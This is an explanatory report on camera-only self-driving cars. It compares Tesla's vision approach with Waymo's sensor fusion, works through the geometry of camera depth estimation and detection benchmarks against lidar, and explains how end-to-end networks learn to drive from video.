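# Camera-only autonomous driving: learning to drive from video, and how its safety is assessed

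## What camera-only driving is, and how the dispute began

A camera-only driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a car using cameras as its only outward-looking sensors, without radar or lidar. Tesla is the best-known builder of such systems. Most other developers of automated cars, including Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, combine cameras with radar and lidar, which engineers call sensor fusion. The two camps disagree about whether a driverless car can be safe with cameras alone. The answer affects how safe driverless cars are and, because cameras cost less than lidar, how quickly they can spread.

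### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, so it is the only one of the three sensors that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. A single image does not record distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing views from different positions or successive moments. A camera also emits no light of its own and depends on the sun, street lamps or headlights. In poor light it can miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, and a low sun or oncoming headlights can blind it.

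Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reflection that returns after one microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away. Many pulses together produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar works in complete darkness, and it detects a solid object whether or not any software has learned to recognise it. However, rain, snow and fog can block the pulses, and the point cloud contains no colour.

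Radar does the same with radio waves, and the change in frequency of the echo also gives the object's speed relative to the car. Fog and rain hardly affect radar, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's or a lidar's. The case for fusion is that these sensors have different weaknesses. Miller gives an example in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a history of the dispute. In a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust from the vehicle ahead hid the course from camera and lidar.

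### Who is responsible, and where

Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. A supervised system (Level 2) steers and brakes while a human watches the road and stays responsible. A driverless system (Level 4) drives within set limits without relying on a human to take over. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted.

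The level describes who is responsible and is a poor guide to how well the car drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) uses the industry's informal label "L2++" for systems that can handle a whole trip through a city, from choosing lanes to crossing junctions, while the driver only watches. These systems are still Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) is such a system when it runs in a customer's car, and Tesla added "Supervised" to its name in early 2024. Closely related software has to meet the Level 4 standard when it drives a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

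A driverless system operates within set limits, called its operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and light in which its makers designed it to work. Waymo starts within a boundary drawn on a city map and widens it as results come in. Tesla's service in Austin covered about 245 square miles in late 2025, by Miller's account. The domain matters to an argument about sensors because a company can deal with a weakness by excluding the conditions that expose it, for example by keeping its fleet parked in fog.

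### Separate parts or one network

For about two decades, most developers built self-driving software as a chain of parts. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual order. The first part combines sensor readings with a map to work out where the car is. Perception then finds and classifies the objects around it, prediction forecasts where they will go over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test and replace each part separately, and after a mistake they can look for the part that caused it. The drawback is that people have to write rules for traffic situations, and there are more kinds of situation than anyone can cover.

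End-to-end learning trains one network to turn sensor input into driving output. During training, the software compares the network's driving with the desired driving and uses the error to adjust the whole network, including the layers that first process the images. Engineers do not have to specify in advance what the intermediate layers should represent, but faults are harder to diagnose. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers may have no separate perception part to inspect.

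Some systems combine end-to-end training with separate networks. According to Miller, Waymo trains its whole system together, passing errors back through all of it, but keeps perception and planning in separate networks so that engineers can still tell whether the system failed to see something or made a bad decision.

### How Tesla and the rest parted ways

Self-driving cars used cameras before they used lidar. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with forward-facing video cameras, and in 1995 his team covered 1,600 kilometres of open road with the computer driving 95% of the time. According to Miller, the cars' main weakness, which is still relevant, was that they reacted late when another car cut in. The software measured distance from the way objects shifted between frames, and it needed several frames to do so.

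Driverless cars adopted lidar during a series of races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. No entrant finished the first, in 2004. Stanford University's car Stanley won the second a year later with five lidars, a colour camera and two radar antennas. Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won a race through a mock city in 2007 with cameras, four radars and 11 lidars, which together cost more than $250,000. Google started its own car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford effort, and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. By then, combining data from different types of sensors was the standard approach.

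Tesla broke with this approach in the same year, when it began fitting all its cars with cameras and a computer meant for eventual self-driving, but no lidar. At a company event in April 2019, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI work, reminded the audience that they had driven there without "shooting lasers" out of their eyes. Teslas still carried radar at the time, so the dispute was at first only about lidar.

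Tesla dropped radar next. It announced in May 2021 that it would leave radar out of the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States, and soon afterwards version 9 of FSD stopped using radar readings altogether, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. The Model S and Model X for North America followed in mid-February 2022, according to the Tesla support page cited in Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* (2022). Tesla argued that roads suit drivers who use their eyes, and that radar data would only make the system's view of its surroundings worse. Until May 2022, Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph in the cars without radar, as Electrek (2022) reported.

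In October 2022 Tesla also began to drop ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound and mostly help with parking. Each car had 12 in its bumpers. The Model 3 and Model Y lost them first, with the Model S and Model X due to follow in 2023, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*.

Sources disagree about whether Tesla stayed camera-only. Miller writes that in late 2023 the company quietly put a high-resolution radar back into its Hardware 4 equipment and fed the readings into its network. But ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, calls the system camera-only, and Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, still described Tesla in November as relying on cameras alone. Some cars may well contain the radar, but it seems unlikely that Tesla's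 current driving software depends on it.

The software changed as much as the sensors did. Until 2024, FSD made many of its driving decisions with thousands of lines of hand-written code. Version 12 replaced them with a single network trained on driving data from the fleet. Version 13 took in sharper video at about 36 frames a second, and version 14 made the network roughly 30 times as large as in version 12 and added microphones to detect sirens. (A car with microphones still counts as camera-only here, since the term refers to the sensors that look outward.) Version 15, the newest, reached a first group of customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release planned for December, according to Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. Tesla credits the part that interprets camera images, which it trained on millions of internet videos, with a 25-fold improvement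 in the rate of critical interventions, the occasions when a human has to step in. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not given the starting figure. The news site Electrek, cited by Faisal, estimates that the new version drives about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which would put the old one at about 2,000.

### Robotaxis on the road

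Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It used ordinary Model Y cars with a company employee in the passenger seat and remote staff who could watch and potentially intervene. By September 2026 the service had spread to five more cities in Texas and Florida. The website RobotaxiTracker, cited by ABC News, counted more than 200 cars running with no safety driver aboard.

The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals, joined them in Austin on 3 September 2026. Tesla had shown a prototype in October 2024, started production in 2026 and tested production cars on public roads that spring. Passengers can press a button to make the car pull over when it is safe, and can contact support staff. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas the evening before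 the launch, 45 of them Cybercabs. That is more than RobotaxiTracker's count, but some registered cars may not carry passengers, or may do so only with a safety driver.

Waymo's fleet is far larger, with more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities at that date. Waymo (2024) introduced its sixth-generation equipment two years earlier, with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones. Waymo says the equipment has a range of up to 500 metres. The cars also work out their position by comparing sensor data with highly detailed maps, as Automotive Dive reported. Driverless operation with the new equipment began in early 2026, and by August about 300 of Waymo's new Ojai robotaxis were using it in commercial service, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

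Waymo has also been removing sensors. Its previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and the total number of sensors has since fallen by 42%, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Most of the sensors removed were cameras, but Waymo still uses cameras, lidar and radar.

### Who else uses what in late 2026

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses cameras, radar and lidar, as Waymo does. Some companies share much of Tesla's outlook but still add sensors besides cameras.

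Rivian, an American electric carmaker, trains an end-to-end network on data from its customers' vehicles, much as Tesla does. Its cars currently drive hands-free using cameras and radar. The next generation of its equipment has 11 cameras, five radars and one forward lidar. In *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, Castillo (2026) expects Rivian's first cars with lidar to reach customers in 2027. Castillo, who owns two Rivians, reports that the lidar costs the company only a few hundred dollars, but he thinks Rivian will eventually drop it.

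Mobileye supplies driver-assistance systems to dozens of carmakers. It became known for its camera-based systems, and its basic products use cameras with simple radar. For robotaxis, it adds lidar in an unusual arrangement. According to Miller, two subsystems run in parallel, each meant to drive safely on its own, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar.

The British company Wayve relies mainly on cameras but does not rule out other sensors. Its networks turn video directly into driving commands, and as of late 2025 its vehicles also used satellite positioning, motion sensors and occasionally radar. Wayve sells its software to carmakers, so the sensors may differ from one model to the next. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put the software into future cars within two years as driving assistance. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer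 vehicles*, counts this as Wayve's third such deal in nine months. Wayve and Uber also began carrying passengers in London that month, with drivers still on board, according to Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*.

### Three claims that people run together

Supporters of camera-only driving usually defend three claims at once:

- Cameras suffice for perception: images contain enough information to locate everything that matters on the road, and software can extract it in time.
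- Driving is best learned from video, by training a network on recorded driving instead of writing rules.
- The result is safe enough without a human, in some stated domain and by some stated standard.

None of these claims implies the others, and the companies above combine them in most of the possible ways. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 but kept its hand-written driving code until 2024, so for about three years it relied on cameras for perception without learning the whole task end to end. Rivian is pursuing learned driving but doubts that cameras are enough. Mobileye thinks a camera subsystem can drive safely by itself, but wants a second subsystem before it removes the driver. A company that sells only supervised systems does not need to claim that they are safe without a human.

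End-to-end training does not require images as input, but learning from data is especially easy to confuse with relying on cameras because Tesla does both. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that some end-to-end networks also take in radar, laser and audio data, and Rivian's planned system is an example. Rivian also intends to use recordings from its cars with lidar to train the software of its cars without it.

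People often use evidence for one claim to support another. Nebot and Berrio Perez conclude from Tesla's first months in Austin that a camera-only system on production hardware can perform robustly within a defined area. This is some support for the claim about perception, but weak support for the claim about safety without a human, since Tesla had an employee in every car. Miller draws the opposite conclusion, that sensor fusion is superior, from Waymo's better safety record. But the two companies also differ in their maps, software structure, choice of roads and years of practice, and any of these could account for part of the gap. Isolating lidar's contribution would require removing it and keeping everything else the same.

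## How cameras measure distance and movement

Researchers can test perception more fairly than any other part of the dispute, because they can run camera software and lidar software on recordings of the same streets. Cameras start at a disadvantage because each pixel records light that arrived along a straight line, but not how far the light travelled. A car 50 metres away looks exactly like a half-size model of it 25 metres away, so software has to work out the distance from other cues.

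### Size and ground contact

If the software recognises an object, it can use the object's usual height to estimate its distance. An object of height H at distance Z appears h = fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall covers 60 pixels at 50 metres and 20 pixels at 150 metres. The software can assume H, measure h and solve for Z, but any error in the assumed height produces the same percentage error in the distance. If it mistakes a child 1.2 metres tall for an adult of 1.7 metres, it will place the child about 40% too far away.

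Software can estimate an object's distance from the point where it touches the ground, without guessing the object's size. On a flat road, the point where a tyre touches the ground appears lower in the image the nearer the tyre is. For a camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, that point lies 60 pixels below the horizon at 50 metres and 20 pixels below it at 150 metres. Hills and the car's own pitching cause errors in the calculation. If braking tips the nose down by a tenth of a degree, the whole scene moves up in the image by about 3.5 pixels. Unless the software corrects for this, an object at 50 metres seems to be at 53 metres, and one at 150 metres seems to be at 182.

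### Overlap between cameras

Two cameras with overlapping views can measure distance without knowing anything about the object. A nearby point appears in clearly different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. If the cameras sit side by side at a distance B, and the point shifts by d pixels from one image to the other, then

Z = fB/d

The shift d shrinks as the distance grows, so a small mistake in measuring it matters more and more. Differentiating the formula gives the distance error δZ that follows from an error δd in the shift:

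δZ ≈ Z²·δd/(fB)

Suppose the focal length f is 2,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, and the software matches points to within a quarter of a pixel. At 50 metres, the shift is 12 pixels and the error is about 1 metre. At 150 metres, the shift is 4 pixels and the error is 9.4 metres, so three times the distance gives nine times the error. Mounting the cameras farther apart or using longer lenses reduces the error in proportion, but longer lenses narrow the view, and widely spaced cameras are harder to keep aligned.

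Lidar's range error is typically a few centimetres and is much the same at 150 metres as at 50, because it depends mainly on how precisely the sensor times the echo. However, the points it measures spread out with distance. If neighbouring pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, the points are 9 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 26 centimetres apart at 150 metres, so few of them hit a small, distant object.

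Whether an error of 9.4 metres is dangerous depends on how much room the car has to stop. Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues (2026), in *FastBEVFusion*, put the emergency stopping distance from 120 km/h at 72 metres, and add about 10 metres if the perception software takes a third of a second to respond. A car that first notices an obstacle at 150 metres therefore has more than two seconds to improve its estimate before it must brake hard. By 72 metres, the stereo error in the example has fallen to about 2 metres. The error matters more if the car notices the obstacle late or cannot tell whether it is moving.

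### Parallax and movement

A moving car can also estimate distance by comparing successive images, as the Dickmanns cars did in the 1990s. According to Miller, Tesla uses both this method and the overlapping views of its cars' eight outside cameras, and estimates that its cars can see other vehicles about 250 metres ahead. Seeing a vehicle at that range is much easier than measuring its distance. The stereo pair in the example would have an error of 26 metres at that range.

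Parallax from forward motion works well for objects to the side but badly for those straight ahead, which are the ones the car may hit. If a forward-facing camera has a focal length of f pixels, a point Z metres ahead and X metres to the side of the car's line of travel appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image. As the car approaches, Z falls and the point drifts outwards. If the car drives 10 metres towards a lamp post that is 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side, the post's image moves from 200 to 222 pixels off centre, which is easy to measure. The edge of a stopped car that starts at the same distance ahead, but only 1 metre to the side, moves from 20 to 22 pixels. A point exactly on the line of travel does not move at all, since X is zero.

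Estimating distance from parallax also requires the object to stand still. A car ahead that travels at the same speed as the camera stays in the same place in the image however near it is, just as a very distant object would.

Miller argues that this puts cameras at a disadvantage when a car comes over a hill towards a stopped vehicle. Lidar measures the distance as soon as the vehicle is in view, while camera software needs more time. The argument is strongest for unfamiliar objects, because the software can roughly estimate the distance to a car or lorry from the first image, using its size and where it touches the road.

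Speed is harder to measure than distance. If software compares two stereo estimates of distance made half a second apart at around 150 metres, each with an independent error of 9.4 metres, the typical speed error is about 95 km/h, too large to tell a stopped car from a moving one. Software can do better by measuring how fast an object's image grows. For a camera approaching at 120 km/h, the image of a stopped car 150 metres away grows from 20 to 22.5 pixels in half a second. Dividing the image's size by its rate of growth gives the time to collision, about 4.5 seconds, without estimating distance. This still depends on detecting a change of two or three pixels, whereas radar measures relative speed directly.

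### Depth from a neural network

Modern systems usually estimate distance with a neural network rather than applying these formulas one at a time. Developers train the network on images with known distances, and it learns to estimate a distance for every pixel. It can combine size, ground contact, overlap and parallax with cues that are hard to write down, such as the way a road narrows.

The errors of such a network do not necessarily grow with the square of the distance, because at long range, where stereo becomes unreliable, the network can use what it has learned about the sizes of cars and roads. But like stereo, it has less information about distant objects. A car that covers 20 pixels provides less evidence than one that covers 60, whatever software processes the image.

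*Foundation4D* (2026), a research model from NVIDIA, gives an idea of current accuracy. On 1,253 recordings from six cameras, its distance estimates were off by an average of 8%, which would be 4 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Of these estimates, 95% were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. After extra training for two public datasets, the average error was 9% on Waymo's and 15% on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Four rival models did worse on both. These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers first rescaled its estimates for each recording to fit the car's true path. A car on the road doesn't know its true path, but it can use its wheel speed to check the scale.

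### From camera images to an overhead view

Planning requires knowing where things are around the car, and a distance for each pixel is only part of that. Most systems therefore turn the images into a shared description of the scene.

The first step is to extract features, which are lists of numbers describing what each part of an image contains. *Foundation4D* divides each image into a 74 by 74 grid of patches and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. These numbers can encode edges and textures as well as more abstract properties, such as whether a patch probably belongs to a vehicle.

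The software then moves the features into an overhead view, a grid that represents the road as seen from above. Each camera's position and direction are known, so the software can calculate the ray for every patch, but not how far along the ray the feature belongs. *CAM3DNet* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several solutions. An influential one, Lift, Splat, Shoot, predicts a probability for each possible distance and spreads the feature along the ray accordingly. Faster methods give every distance the same weight. Sanitz and colleagues also do this, then train a further layer to match the spread-out image features with lidar data.

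Other systems work in the opposite direction, from the overhead grid to the camera images. For each grid cell, *Foundation4D* takes four points at different heights, calculates where they would appear in the images, and collects the features from there. In NVIDIA's tests, replacing the Lift, Splat, Shoot method with this one raised a score for locating filled space from 24.0 to 27.1 out of 100. Pang and colleagues point out that both approaches can blur small and distant objects. Their detector keeps a list of about 900 candidate objects instead of a complete grid, adds others suggested by the current images, and repeatedly corrects the position of each by checking it against the images.

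The software also uses earlier images, because they can contain useful information about objects that are now hidden, such as a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van. It has to adjust this older information for the movement of both the car and the objects. Pang and colleagues store the 256 highest-confidence candidates from each of four earlier moments and update each one's position using its estimated speed. In *Foundation4D*, increasing the input from two moments, 0.07 seconds apart, to 32 moments spread over about two seconds raised the detection score from 37.0 to 47.0 without any retraining. Adding a third second raised it by only another 0.6 points. The model processes a whole stretch of video at once, so some of the gain may come from later images, which a car on the road would not have.

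Many systems also produce an occupancy grid by dividing the space around the car into small boxes and estimating whether each is filled. *Foundation4D* uses boxes 20 centimetres wide, from 20 metres behind the car to 100 metres ahead. A separate output classifies what fills each box, so the software can mark a fallen ladder as an obstacle even if it has no category for ladders. This removes one weakness of ordinary object detectors, which may miss objects they cannot classify. But unlike lidar, the network has to learn from examples what filled space looks like, so it can still misjudge an object that looks unusual.

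### Lidar as a training target

A network that estimates distance has to learn from true distances, and people cannot label these by looking at images. One solution is to fit lidar to the cars that collect training data. The network receives only the images, and training adjusts it until its estimates agree with the lidar measurements. The finished network can then run in a car without lidar. A detector called BEVDepth introduced this method for overhead views, and Pang and colleagues credit it with a large improvement in placing image features at the right distance.

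NVIDIA trained its model on about 695 hours of driving, recorded with six cameras and a 128-beam lidar. A single lidar scan leaves most pixels without a measurement, so NVIDIA combined scans for its new test set. For buildings and roads, it combined points from a whole recording. For a moving car, the software took points from up to ten scans and shifted them to where the car was when the image was taken. It then projected all the points into each camera's view and removed those hidden behind nearer objects. NVIDIA also sorted the same points into small boxes to produce the correct answers for the occupancy grid.

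A car that drives using only cameras is called "camera-only" even if its developers used lidar data to train it. Training on lidar data teaches a network to make better use of an image, but it cannot add detail that the image never contained.

Lidar can also help a camera-only car by providing a map. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the car a three-dimensional map from earlier drives. The map contains only the fixed surroundings, but knowing exactly where the road and walls are reduces the uncertainty about the distance to other cars. The method works only if somebody has mapped the area first.

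### How cameras compare with lidar on detection

The most widely used public benchmark for comparing detectors is nuScenes. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. Detectors have to find ten kinds of object, including cars, pedestrians and traffic cones.

*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the benchmark's scoring rules. A detection is correct if its centre is close enough, measured along the ground, to the centre of a real object of the same kind. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and accepting detections with lower scores finds more real objects but also more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off as a number from 0 to 100. The benchmark calculates it for each kind of object at distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the mean of these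 values is called mAP.

A second score, NDS, gives half its weight to mAP. The other half depends on how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation, speed and state of the objects it finds.

The table shows recent results on the official test scenes. The camera scores come from *PQR3D* (2026), which compares its own detector with earlier ones such as RayDN. The other scores come from *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) and *CrossRay3D* (2025).

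| Sensors | Detector | mAP | NDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, including later images | PQR3D | 64.9 | 71.6 | *PQR3D* |
| Cameras, without later images | RayDN | 63.1 | 68.6 | *PQR3D* |
| Lidar | TransFusion-L | 65.5 | 70.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Lidar | CrossRay3D, lidar version | not given | 71.4 | *CrossRay3D* |
| Cameras and lidar | CrossRay3D, base version | 71.8 | 74.0 | *CrossRay3D* |
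| Cameras and lidar | SARFusion | 72.5 | 74.4 | Zhao and colleagues |

On the nuScenes benchmark, the best camera detectors now score about as well as detectors that use only lidar, and combining the two adds another seven to nine points of mAP. But the benchmark favours cameras in some ways. Its lidar has a quarter as many beams as the one NVIDIA used, and a detection up to 4 metres out of place can still earn some credit. Most importantly, it counts vehicles only up to 50 metres away and pedestrians only up to 40. A car at 120 km/h needs 72 metres to stop, so nuScenes scores are of little use for judging motorway driving. One rule puts cameras at a disadvantage, because it excludes objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, including any that only a camera could have found.

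Camera-based systems detect objects less accurately at longer range. On NVIDIA's own recordings, *Foundation4D* reached an mAP of 52.2 for the five main kinds of road user within 64 metres, but only 11.2 between 108 and 200 metres. These results came from the complete model, which is far too slow for use in a car because it takes almost ten seconds on a data-centre chip to process 24 moments of video.

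Results on Waymo's public dataset show that much of the difficulty in detecting objects with cameras is estimating their distance. The dataset's camera benchmark counts a detection as correct despite an error along the line of sight, up to a limit. Pang and colleagues' detector scored 57.6 under this rule, but 41.3 with points deducted according to the size of those errors. The score fell because the detector placed many objects in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

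Lidar also gets worse with distance, so the fairest comparison tests both sensors on the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the nuScenes validation scenes and checked the results for each of 187,544 objects. Within 10 metres, the camera detector found 81% and the lidar detector 84%. The figures were 38% and 57% between 30 and 50 metres, and 23% and 38% beyond 50 metres. The camera detector had an mAP of 55, lower than the best current ones, so the gap today is probably smaller. The researchers also required the predicted and real boxes to overlap, which penalises errors in distance more heavily than the usual nuScenes rule.

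### How they compare on occupancy

Researchers score a predicted occupancy grid by comparing it with the true one. For each category, they divide the number of boxes assigned to it in both grids by the number assigned to it in at least one. This ratio is called intersection over union, and researchers report its mean across categories (mIoU). *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2025) describes a common version of the test, Occ3D, whose grid extends 40 metres in each direction and has boxes 40 centimetres wide.

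On Occ3D, the camera-only *DualPathOcc* (2026) scored 37.4, or 39.7 with a finer internal grid. *GaussianOcc3D* (2026), which combines cameras and lidar, scored 49.4. The gap of about ten points overstates the advantage of lidar, since DualPathOcc used only images from a single moment. The correct answers in such tests also come largely from lidar, which favours systems that use it.

Scores from different grids are not comparable. On another version of nuScenes, with boxes half a metre wide, GaussianOcc3D scored only 28.9. *TFusionOcc* (2026), which also uses cameras and lidar, scored 31.5 on that version. It scored 47.0 when it only had to detect whether a box was filled, evidently because identifying the object is harder.

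Cameras again perform much worse at longer distances. For *Foundation4D*, the score for filled space fell from 35.0 in the first 50 metres to 22.9 in the next 50, and the score for boxes occupied by people fell from 8.3 to 0.8. All these scores are low because the test includes hidden parts of the scene, but a score below 1 means that the grid contains almost no usable information about pedestrians at that range.

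### What an average score hides

A detector's average score can improve while it remains poor at detecting an important type of object. Cao and colleagues compared a camera detector and a lidar detector object by object. Both detectors found 37.8% of objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The share missed by both was 37.1% for pedestrians and 23.0% for cars. The camera detector did slightly better than the lidar detector on traffic cones, which return few laser pulses, and much worse on trucks.

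These numbers refer to single moments, and many of the missed objects were far away or partly hidden, so they do not mean that a car would be unaware of a third of its surroundings. But the two detectors tend to miss the same objects. If their misses had been independent, the share of objects missed by both would have been only about 21%.

Mean average precision (mAP) also does not reflect how dangerous an error is. Missing a pedestrian 8 metres ahead lowers the score no more than missing one on the far pavement. Nor does mAP distinguish between missing a person in one image and finding them in the next, which is usually harmless, and missing them for two seconds, which may be fatal. *SToRe3D* (2026) partly addresses this by also reporting scores for only the objects that matter to the car's planned path.

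Changing the weighting cannot reveal failures that are absent from the recordings. The 150 test scenes of nuScenes total 50 minutes of driving, so a perception failure that occurs once in a thousand hours would most likely not appear in them. The score also covers only ten kinds of object, so failing to detect a deer or a mattress on the road does not lower it.

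## How a car learns to drive from video

Once a car has located everything around it, it still has to decide what to do. Most developers of camera-based systems now train a network to make that decision by copying people, a method called imitation learning. Recorded driving suits this method well because it pairs the camera footage with what the driver did next.

### The training loop

Cars record video together with the driver's steering, speed and path. Most driving is uneventful, so software selects the informative clips. Developers train a neural network on these clips until its output resembles what the drivers did, then install it in their cars. They repeatedly collect situations in which the network failed or a driver took over, add them to the training data and retrain it.

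Some networks output steering and acceleration directly. Others output a path, and a separate controller steers the car along it. A test network at NVIDIA, described by Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predicts 15 positions over the next three seconds from the images of one or three cameras. In its simplest form, the quantity that training reduces is

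L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖p̂ᵢₜ − pᵢₜ‖²

Here N is the number of clips, pᵢₜ is the car's real position t steps after the images of clip i, p̂ᵢₜ is the position the network predicts, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. If the predicted path is half a metre off at all 15 points, the clip adds 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 to the sum. Developers adjust the formula. For example, *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tolerates larger errors at later points of the path.

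The formula measures how closely the car's path matches a human driver's, but not how dangerous the path is. A path half a metre too far to the right receives the same penalty whether that space is empty or contains a cyclist.

Takeovers are useful for retraining because they show where the current network fails. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) reports closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what it sees next, on five kinds of difficult situation. The original network succeeded in 70.9% of them. Training it to copy the drivers who had taken over raised this to 75.3%, and a method meant to make the car act earlier raised it to 81.6%. The second method probably did better because a driver who takes over late demonstrates an emergency manoeuvre rather than how to avoid the emergency. In one example, the original network braked at only 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while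 the retrained one braked earlier, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

### Tesla's account of its system

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's system at a research workshop in October 2025. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), one network takes in camera video, the route, and motion data such as the car's speed, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Engineers can also have the network identify vehicles, traffic lights or road edges, but the car does not need these outputs to drive.

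Elluswamy's main argument for end-to-end training is that nobody can write down what people want from a driver. Braking late is uncomfortable and braking early is slow, and the right compromise changes with speed and situation. In one of his videos, a Tesla avoids a large puddle by moving into the oncoming lane, which is empty for a long way ahead. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to using the wrong side of the road. In another video, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross. Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" in a post on X quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and argued that a network trained on human driving learns human values.

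He also gave two technical reasons. First, when a separate perception part passes a list of objects to a planning part, the list leaves out information, including how uncertain each detection is. Second, a single network takes the same time to process every scene, while code with many branches can take longer in some scenes than in others.

One weakness of the argument about values is that people also speed and follow too closely. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) himself described the worst human drivers as dangerous. A developer therefore has to choose which drivers to copy. The Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used only driving by the company's own safety drivers.

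The first of three difficulties Elluswamy named is the size of the input. If seven cameras each record 36 images a second and the network considers the last 30 seconds, it has to process 7,560 images, or 37.8 billion pixels at 5 megapixels each. Dividing them into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with each patch as one unit of input (a token), gives about 1.5 billion tokens. Elluswamy put the total at two billion with other inputs, which is generous, since 30 seconds of sound adds only about 1.5 million samples. In the 2026 talk he called these figures an illustration, not the exact configuration. For comparison, he put the input of leading language models at around a million tokens. The car's network has to reduce its much larger input to two numbers, on a computer that fits in the car.

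Tesla relies on its fleet to provide enough examples. Teslarati reports Elluswamy's claim that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is 4.4 million hours, or about half an hour from each of the roughly eight million cars Tesla had built by then, so the claim is plausible. The figure measures how much the cars drive, not how much Tesla trains on. Elluswamy said in the talk that the fleet generates more data than Tesla could ever store.

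The cars therefore need rules for what to send back. Tesla uses fixed triggers, small networks that detect particular situations, and comparisons between what the driving network predicted and what happened. The last method finds situations that no engineer thought to look for. Elluswamy credits the data collected this way with the behaviour in one video, where a car ahead spins on a motorway and is about to bounce off the barrier into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla is already braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car hits the barrier. The video doesn't show how often the system reacts this early.

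Elluswamy's second difficulty is finding out why a network did something, which also matters to anyone who has to certify it. Tesla's engineers can have the network produce a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. The third, which he considers the hardest, is evaluation. He warned that a network can match recorded driving very well and still drive badly. Tesla partly uses generated video to evaluate its networks.

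### How small errors grow

A network that only copies human drivers is trained mostly on video from the middle of the lane, because people keep their cars there. If a small steering error makes the car drift towards the edge, the view no longer resembles the training data, and the network's next decision is likely to be worse. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad the effect can get. Suppose the network makes a bad decision with probability ε in familiar situations, and a drive consists of T decisions. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number of bad decisions would be εT. In the worst case, however, one mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is bad too. A mistake at the start spoils all T decisions and one in the middle spoils half of them, so the expected total is about εT²/2.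 They proved that the expected number of bad decisions can exceed the human driver's by at most εT².

If ε = 0.0001 and a drive lasts 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, then T = 1,000 and εT is 0.1, which would mean one bad decision in every ten drives. The upper limit, εT², is 100 bad decisions in a single drive, and the simple sum gives about 50. Doubling the length of the drive doubles εT but quadruples the other two numbers.

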